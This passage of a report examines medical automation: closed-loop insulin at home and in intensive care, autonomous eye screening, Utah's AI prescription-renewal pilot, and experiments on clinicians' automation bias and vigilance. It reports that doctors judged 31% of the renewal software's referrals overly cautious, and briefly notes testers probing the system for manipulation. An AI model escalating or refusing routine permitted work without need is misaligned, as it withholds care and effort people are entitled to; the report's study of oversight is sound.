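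Leelarathna and colleagues cite a Japanese study of 208 intensive care patients on the STG-22, a bedside machine that measures glucose directly in the blood. It kept glucose between 4 and 10 mmol/l 88% of the time, with no episodes of low glucose. The study looked back at patients the unit had already treated, so at least one hospital was using the machine on a fair number of people. But the STG-22 draws 2 ml of blood an hour and is expensive, which limited its use. Sensors under the skin avoid the need to draw blood continually, but in 2013 their value in everyday intensive care was unproven. There is little evidence that fully automatic control has become routine since.

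### Work, benefit and blame in the two settings

At home, the person who supervises the system also benefits from it. An adult with diabetes counts carbohydrates, changes the sensor and answers the alarms, and in return has steadier glucose, fewer decisions to make and usually better sleep. In intensive care, nurses supervise the system, and any health benefit goes to the patient. Nurses benefit only if the system saves them more work than it creates, and the Cambridge trial did not establish whether it does.

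Patients also benefit from the setup for much longer at home than in intensive care. The young people in Colorado spent one or two weeks in manual mode before learning to use Auto Mode, a small nuisance for a pump with a four-year warranty. An intensive care patient needs a new sensor and an hour's warm-up for a stay that may last only a few days. Three of the 24 patients in Cambridge left the unit before the 48 hours ended, and two needed a replacement sensor because of a scan.

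Home users can check their overnight glucose each morning and compare it with the nights before they had the system, and a few months later a blood test confirms the change. A hospital nurse can also watch the glucose reading, but has no memory of how the patient did under the old method. If better control prevented one infection in every fifty patients, no nurse could tell which patient had been spared. Home users therefore have a much better chance of learning from experience alone how much to trust the system.

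Responsibility for mistakes also differs between home and hospital. An adult who enters the wrong amount of carbohydrate mostly endangers themselves, and liability is not among the reasons for stopping in Lal's study. A hospital that lets a machine give insulin to an unconscious patient may have to explain that decision to the patient's family or a court. This could easily make hospitals more cautious, but it is unclear how much it has affected their decisions on automatic insulin.

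Parents of young children resemble both groups. They supervise treatment for somebody else, as nurses do, but they are always on duty and share directly in the benefit. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* cites interviews with parents who were more willing to allow school trips and sleepovers once their child had a closed-loop system.

### Does relief from work explain adoption?

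Comparing home with hospital is a poor way to test whether automation spreads when the supervisor is also the person whose work it removes. The comparison fits that idea, but home systems also have public money and dozens of randomised trials behind them, and the intensive care systems had neither. Comparisons among home users are more useful.

The pivotal trials of the 670G and the 780G showed gains of similar size in adults (5.0 and 4.2 percentage points of time in range), although adolescents gained more with the 780G. Yet a third of users abandoned the 670G's automatic mode, while 780G users stayed in theirs nearly all the time. The amount of work each system left to its users is a better explanation for this difference than evidence of benefit alone. The 670G made some decisions for users but added calibrations and alarms, so it saved many of them little work overall. Loop also supports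 this explanation, since its users adopted automation without a funding programme or an approved product.

In mid-2025/26, 70% of under-19s in England used a hybrid system, against only 11% of adults. The funding rules explain this gap much better than relief from work, which cannot explain it because adults do all the work themselves and so have at least as much effort to save. Every child was eligible, the rollout concentrated on children for its first two years, and Atkin reports that the budget assumed 90% coverage of children up to 12 but only 30% of eligible adults.

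At the end of 2024/25, use of automated insulin delivery among under-19s ranged from 37% in one local health area to 79% in another. The wish to sleep through the night is unlikely to vary that much across England, so the gap probably reflects differences in what services offer. Most people accept a system when offered one. Diabetes Times' *National Pregnancy in Diabetes Audit 2025 published* (2026) reports that 76.8% of pregnant women who were offered a system accepted, with no difference between social or ethnic groups, though pregnancy gives people an unusually strong reason to want good glucose control.

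Professionals also control access to automated insulin delivery at home, and the system does not necessarily reduce their work. Someone in the clinic has to decide that the patient is suitable, order the equipment and teach them to use it. National Health Executive's *People with learning disabilities missing out on life-changing diabetes technology* describes a November 2026 report that found unequal access for people with learning disabilities and mental health conditions. The problems included a lack of training and concerns about the workforce. These patients may need more help from staff to get started, so a clinic short of nurses has a reason to delay starting them on the system even if they would benefit a great deal.

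Funding and evidence are hard to separate as explanations, because NICE would not have approved the systems without good trials. Together they seem to determine who gets a system, while whether people keep it seems to depend on how much work it takes and how much benefit they can see. The last three years of England's rollout will test this better, because they focus on adults, who will then have both funding and a reason to use the systems. If adults' use still stalls far below children's, other factors must also matter, such as a shortage of clinic staff or adults' satisfaction with their current treatment.

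## Diagnosis and prescription renewal without a clinician's review

This section covers two systems. One examines photographs of a patient's eyes and decides whether the patient needs a specialist, and the other decides whether to renew a prescription. Neither runs a feedback loop that measures the effect of its decision and corrects it. They are relevant because their designers set out to remove the supervisor for the individual case, which every system so far has kept. The eye-screening system has worked without that supervisor since 2018. The prescription system is meant to phase out case-by-case supervision, and seven months into its pilot a doctor was still approving every renewal.

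### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), often without symptoms until sight begins to fail. Many people with diabetes skip the recommended eye examinations, which usually require a separate appointment with a specialist. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is a device that screens patients during an ordinary diabetes or primary care visit. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

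A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area used for sharp vision. If the photographs are good enough, the software checks them for more than mild retinopathy. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should be screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are still too poor after another attempt, the software gives no result and the patient needs an ordinary eye examination.

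The software analyses only the photographs. It does not check for glaucoma, and it has no information about the patient's symptoms. The FDA therefore limited its use to adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and advised against using it for people with symptoms such as blurred vision. The FDA also advised against using it in pregnancy, when retinopathy can worsen quickly.

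Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 adults at ten American primary care sites, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 participants with both results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, the published sensitivity was 87.2% (the share of patients with more than mild disease it flagged) and the specificity was 90.7% (the share of the others it cleared).

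At those rates, screening 1,000 people in a clinic where 10% have the disease would find 87 of the 100 who have it and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease. A specialist would soon discover the unnecessary referrals, but the 13 missed patients would not be due for another check for a year.

Specialists also miss disease in some patients, and they cannot examine patients who never come. The ACCESS trial (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an automatic eye examination at their diabetes clinic or referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the automatic examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred. Of the 25 with an abnormal automatic result, 16 went on to see a specialist. The trial is strong evidence that offering the examination at the diabetes clinic gets more patients examined, but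 it was too small to show whether this saved anyone's sight. Its participants were also younger than the FDA's original authorisation allowed.

Despite these results, few clinics seem to have used the technology in its first years. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched about 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. They found 15,097 under the billing code for automatic retinopathy screening, which also covers competing products. That is about one claim for every 2,000 of the roughly 30 million people in the United States with diagnosed diabetes. Claims miss screenings that clinics didn't bill for, and the code dates only from 2021, but neither could hide widespread use.

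Wu and colleagues also found that medical AI was used mostly in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals. Cost probably explains this pattern better than distrust does. A small rural practice may have the patients who most need the examination, but it has fewer patients across whom to spread the cost of a camera.

### Who answers for the mistake

A patient can sue a doctor who reads the photographs and misses the disease, but no doctor reads them when a clinic uses IDx-DR. The system's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for its performance and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that any company selling an autonomous system should do the same for harm caused by its diagnostic output, provided the clinic uses the system properly and within its label. The American Medical Association has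 taken a similar position since 2019.

Under that proviso, the maker has not promised to pay if clinic staff screen a pregnant patient or fail to pass on a positive result. It is also unclear whether the promise covers the 13 missed patients in the example, because the system was performing as advertised when it missed them. A court would have to decide whether an expected miss counts as a fault. The patient can also sue the clinic, whatever the maker has promised.

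When a clinician does make the final decision, a machine's advice gives a patient's lawyer another way to argue that the clinician was at fault. The lawyer can ask why the clinician followed bad advice instead of using their own judgement, or point to the on-screen warning if the clinician overrode good advice.

Two experiments suggest that lay people judge these choices differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient when the doctor rejected advice to give unusual treatment and gave standard care instead.

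In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave participants a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The figure was clearly higher, at about 73%, when the AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was 50%, not reliably different from 56%, so agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection. A second story, about a missed lung cancer, produced a similar pattern.

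Participants in these studies read short stories alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. If real juries react similarly, a cautious clinician has a reason to follow the machine even when their own judgement is better, which weakens the clinician as a safeguard. Removing the clinician's review avoids this pressure, but only if somebody else is then responsible for the result.

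### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft". The agreement allows Doctronic, a telehealth company, to use AI to renew prescriptions. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. The service started in January 2026.

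A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks the patient about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies and any recent change in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

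The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one.

The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, contraceptives and antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the inclusion of metformin, because the memorandum gives kidney tests as an example of information relevant to renewing that drug.

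Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal after it does. In the third phase they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing score.

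Press accounts differ from the signed terms on several points. The examples below come from Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

| Term | Signed agreement | Press account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each drug class (Becker's Hospital Review) |
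| Review in the second phase | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | A 10% sample (Fierce Healthcare) |
| Malpractice insurance | No requirement | Doctronic has a policy that holds the AI to a physician's standard (Becker's Hospital Review) |
| Price of a renewal | Not set | $4 (Becker's Hospital Review) |

The first difference matters most. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would require 2,250 reviews in total. The signed terms instead require 250 patients across all 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Doctors could therefore finish the first phase without reviewing any renewals of some drugs.

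Utah's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, but patients kept their right to sue. However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Malpractice insurance generally pays only what the insured company owes, so if a court upheld these terms, the reported policy could have had very little to cover. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

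### The doctors' objections and the first results

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after launch. The board argued that each refill is a chance to adjust doses and check for side effects, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan.

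The two sides are partly comparing the software with different baselines. The board described what a doctor ought to do at each renewal, while the AI office's memorandum describes how a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office admits it lacks precise data on how closely clinicians look at renewals. It also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and the software has only a pharmacy record and the patient's answers.

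A person could easily get some of the information the AI lacks. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may also not find out about the renewal. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic relies on patients to tell that doctor, though the renewal appears in Surescripts.

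After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The five-month results came from Doctronic's own doctors. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that the first doctor would not yet have approved and 87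 referrals that a doctor considered overly cautious.

A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software. The extra review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides claim that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If so, that is reassuring about consistency, but it doesn't show that the renewals were right, since doctors who agree can both be wrong.

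The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems and wrong refusals before any renewal went out without a doctor's prior approval. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who worried that a company can substantially change an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received.

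Utah has made some changes, which its slides list as an independent evaluation, clearer liability terms, better access to medical records and the removal of one drug. That drug is presumably flecainide, a treatment for abnormal heart rhythms that the AI office had proposed dropping. The office had also wanted patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban to answer extra questions about bleeding before each renewal and to see a doctor regularly. The slides mention only a "clarification of process on certain drugs", so it is unclear whether Utah adopted both measures.

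The state also expanded the programme before Doctronic's pilot had shown how renewals work without prior review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced on 5 October. One allows another company, August AI, to renew prescriptions in phases similar to Doctronic's. The other two cover exercise plans for pelvic floor problems and the prescribing of certain acne drugs. Prescribing these drugs goes further than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

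### Reviewing every case or a sample

Utah's third phase would replace a doctor's approval with an audit. A doctor who reviews every renewal can stop a dangerous one before the patient takes the drug, which an audit cannot do. But if Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and a doctor took two minutes to review each one, full review would take about 333 hours a month, compared with about 17 for a 5% sample. Full review would therefore preserve much of the work that the software was supposed to save doctors.

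A sample is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose the software fails to ask about a newly important drug interaction in 2% of renewals. A sample of 500 would contain about ten of these, and somebody should notice the pattern. But if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous for reasons peculiar to that patient, there would be ten such renewals in the month, and the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. Doubling the sample to 10% raises the chance to 65%. Most of the ten patients would still go unnoticed, and the audit would identify the others only after they had collected the drug.

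A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set a sample size. At 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is only ten cases, with an 18% chance of revealing the 2% fault. A small service may need to review nearly every renewal, while a large one can learn a lot from a small fraction.

The first two phases have the same limitation. If each of the 1,250 patients has one renewal and one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, doctors have a 29% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones before the third phase begins.

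Some problems are hard to see in a single case, however carefully a doctor looks. One unnecessary referral looks like sensible caution. Doctors thought 31% of the referrals were unnecessary, but this became clear only when the referrals were counted together. A software update might slightly raise the approval rate for one drug, or the system might more often refuse people who answer in Spanish. A reviewer could miss both problems because each decision looks plausible on its own. To find them, someone has to compare rates over time and between groups of patients. Utah could do this both during full review and after it.

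The audit also has to include cases that no clinician reviews. With IDx-DR, specialists automatically check the positive results, so all the missed disease is among the negatives. In the earlier example, about 1.6% of negative results are wrong, so a clinic that sent 200 of them to an expert reader would expect to find about three missed patients. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87% to 77%, the expected number would rise to between five and six, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Detecting such a decline would take a much larger sample, probably pooled across many clinics. In Utah, the equivalent cases are the renewals the software approves without escalating them, so a quarterly analysis of escalated cases would miss any errors among them.

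An auditor who reads only the software's record can also repeat its mistakes. Utah's doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about fainting, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the record may still look fine. This problem affects case-by-case review as much as sampling. Auditors can address it by collecting new information, such as by telephoning patients, measuring their blood pressure or checking whether they later went to hospital. That takes far more than two minutes per patient, so it is practical only for a sample.

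Finally, somebody has to act on the audit's findings. FDA's unfinished follow-up study of Sedasys would have failed after two rescues by an anaesthesia professional. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but has not specified an error rate that would require it to do so. Setting that rate beforehand is easier than agreeing, after a bad month, on whether the errors justify ending the agreement. The rate could reasonably differ by drug, because a mistaken renewal of an allergy tablet matters far less than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner. For the same reason, the state could require review of only a sample of renewals for the allergy tablet and keep requiring a doctor's approval for the blood thinner.

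## Experiments on how clinicians trust and monitor machines

Requiring a doctor to approve every renewal, or an anaesthetist to supervise a pump, protects patients only if that person can tell good decisions from bad ones. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology organisations, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers usually test this by giving people a machine that makes mistakes, often ones the researchers introduced deliberately, and recording whether people follow it. Most of the clinical experiments are about diagnosis, so their results apply only partly to someone watching an infusion.

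### Rejecting a machine that has been wrong

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm does better than a person. The term became well known through *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), a set of experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In some of them, participants earned money for accurately forecasting business students' performance. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

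In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Those participants were considerably more willing to use the model, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than a lot. This may be part of why people keep using adjustable insulin systems.

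Earlier experiments found that people tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that lay people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and then judge their mistakes harshly. These experiments are older, and none of them involved treating patients.

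The evidence that clinicians behave this way is less direct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians could have done better by copying its answers. Goh's team proposed that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression and that some had written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation.

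Experienced colonoscopists did not find polyps in more patients when they used an AI system in a Norwegian trial (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The software draws a box on the screen around a possible polyp, a growth in the bowel. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 26.7% while using it. Among inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5%.

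Pedersen and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion may have contributed, and report that some doctors found the alert sound disturbing. But experienced doctors may have had less to gain from the software. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and part of the software's benefit in an earlier randomised trial by Repici and colleagues came from finding growths that small.

Clinicians can also have good reasons to ignore a machine. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later test covering 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In a study that measured only how often staff followed the advice, a nurse who stopped rushing to those alerts would appear averse to algorithms.

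### Following a machine that is wrong

Radiologists often follow bad advice when they believe it comes from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

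| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their colleagues to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. In a clinic, that error could lead to unnecessary tests.

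The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists exaggerates the harm from bad advice because it also includes the benefit of good advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of these images correctly unaided, good advice added about 20 points and bad advice took away about 40. The system was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a hospital would accept.

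Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it is better evidence than the BI-RADS experiment that clinicians can perform worse with wrong advice than with none.

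AI errors do not always mislead very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without AI.

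The results may differ from those in mammography because a mark on a scan shows the reader where to check. An expert can look at the marked vessel and decide that it is normal. A BI-RADS category sums up the whole image, so checking it means doing most of the reading again. The aneurysm study had so few readers, though, that it is weak evidence that expertise gives complete protection.

Physicians also follow bad advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unmodified, while the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six that the other group received.

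Physicians who had the unmodified advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who had the modified advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three faulty cases accounted for all of the difference, scores on those cases were lower by an average of about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

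Not all of this is due to the machine. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and it impaired their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A junior doctor can follow a mistaken consultant just as readily, but a machine's error can reach every hospital that uses it.

### Training, warnings and explanations

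All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included evaluating their output critically. They still lost 14 points when given bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the loss.

Case-specific warnings seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models.

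The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show how much the traffic light contributed. The errors the researchers planted may also have been easy for the other models to detect. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and might make the physician more confident in the wrong answer.

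Explanations have a more mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that an explanation in words can help a physician understand and check the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis. But checking takes effort, and a bad recommendation can come with a persuasive explanation.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI model is faulty. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, or about 4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its answer.

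The researchers also made deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and 9 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians could have inferred from the highlighting that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but they rarely seem to have done so. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion about explanations more generally, and adds that they sometimes increase trust in incorrect advice.

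Highlighting on an X-ray only approximates how the model reached its prediction, and software produces it afterwards. Sánchez notes that small changes to the image can alter such explanations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A simple controller can display the actual rule it followed, which a nurse can check against the pressure reading. The disappointing results for explanations of image-reading AI are therefore a poor argument against such controllers.

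### Finding polyps without the software

Studies of whether polyp-detection software erodes endoscopists' skills have had conflicting results. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced the software. According to Sánchez, they compared only colonoscopies done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

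This was an observational study, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. For example, the patients in the second period might have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. Three months is also too short to show whether any effect lasts.

If the software did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have become used to waiting for a box to appear rather than lost their ability to recognize adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which people moved their eyes less when using such software. An endoscopist who has stopped searching the edges of the screen could probably relearn the habit much faster than one who has forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

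The Norwegian trial tested whether an effect remained after researchers removed the software. Its 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal.

| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
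| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Given the group's starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a later rate between 23% and 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a fall of five percentage points. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which made a lasting change in that group harder to detect.

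The Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted performance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the software is removed. That is plausible, but the experienced endoscopists in their own study had found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may never have depended on it, in which case removing it would not reveal much.

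Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years. But doctors can improve with practice in that time, which could hide any loss of skill caused by the software.

A loss like the Polish one would matter most in a hospital that uses the software only some of the time. If the detection rate rose by 9 percentage points with the software on and fell by 6 with it off, the hospital would have to use it for more than 40% of patients to find more adenomas overall. Even then, detection would be worse than before for patients examined without it.

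Endoscopists using detection software still steer the instrument and remove polyps by hand, but anaesthetists using a closed-loop system stop adjusting the dose themselves. If automatic control became routine, their skill at adjusting doses could therefore fade more than these studies suggest.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Vigilance research is older and comes mostly from aviation and simulated control tasks. The best-known finding, described earlier, is that people with several tasks monitor a highly reliable machine less closely. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed failures looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. Two research teams tried moving that display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures.

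In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, participants were better at detecting automation failures when failures were more common, but they still detected fewer than people doing the task manually. This creates a problem for training, because a nurse who practises on a ventilator simulator with a fault every ten minutes may do well there and still miss the one fault that occurs in a year of real shifts.

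To find out whether some people are more prone to complacency, Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online about their attitudes to automation and how often they would check a machine in various imaginary situations. Attitudes to monitoring were moderately related to the answers (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), but attitudes to using automation to reduce workload were not. This correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do on a busy shift, so a hospital would be unwise to choose its supervisors with such a questionnaire.

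*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) summarises research suggesting that people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several other tasks, and they are near the end of a shift. These conditions are common in intensive care. The paper also reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. A closed-loop system that is holding its target gives that signal nearly all the time.

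None of these experiments put an anaesthetist or intensive care nurse in charge of a controller that then failed. The simulated haemorrhage described earlier came close, but its participants did not know that a machine was giving the fluid. A better test would let the controller run well for two hours while the anaesthetist did other work, then make the pressure sensor drift slowly. Researchers could record how long the anaesthetist took to notice and how well they took over, and compare the results with those of anaesthetists adjusting the drug by hand using the same faulty sensor.

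Such a study would be expensive because a fault can surprise each participant only once. After the first fault, the anaesthetist is likely to watch for another, so forty anaesthetists would provide about forty useful observations, however many hours each spent in the simulator.

### From images to infusions

The image-reading experiments apply most directly to advisory systems. An anaesthetist decides whether to accept a fluid suggestion much as a radiologist decides whether to accept a suggested BI-RADS category. Radiologists in experiments usually have only the image, but an anaesthetist can also check the heart rhythm and the amount of blood in the suction bottle, which should make some bad suggestions easier to reject.

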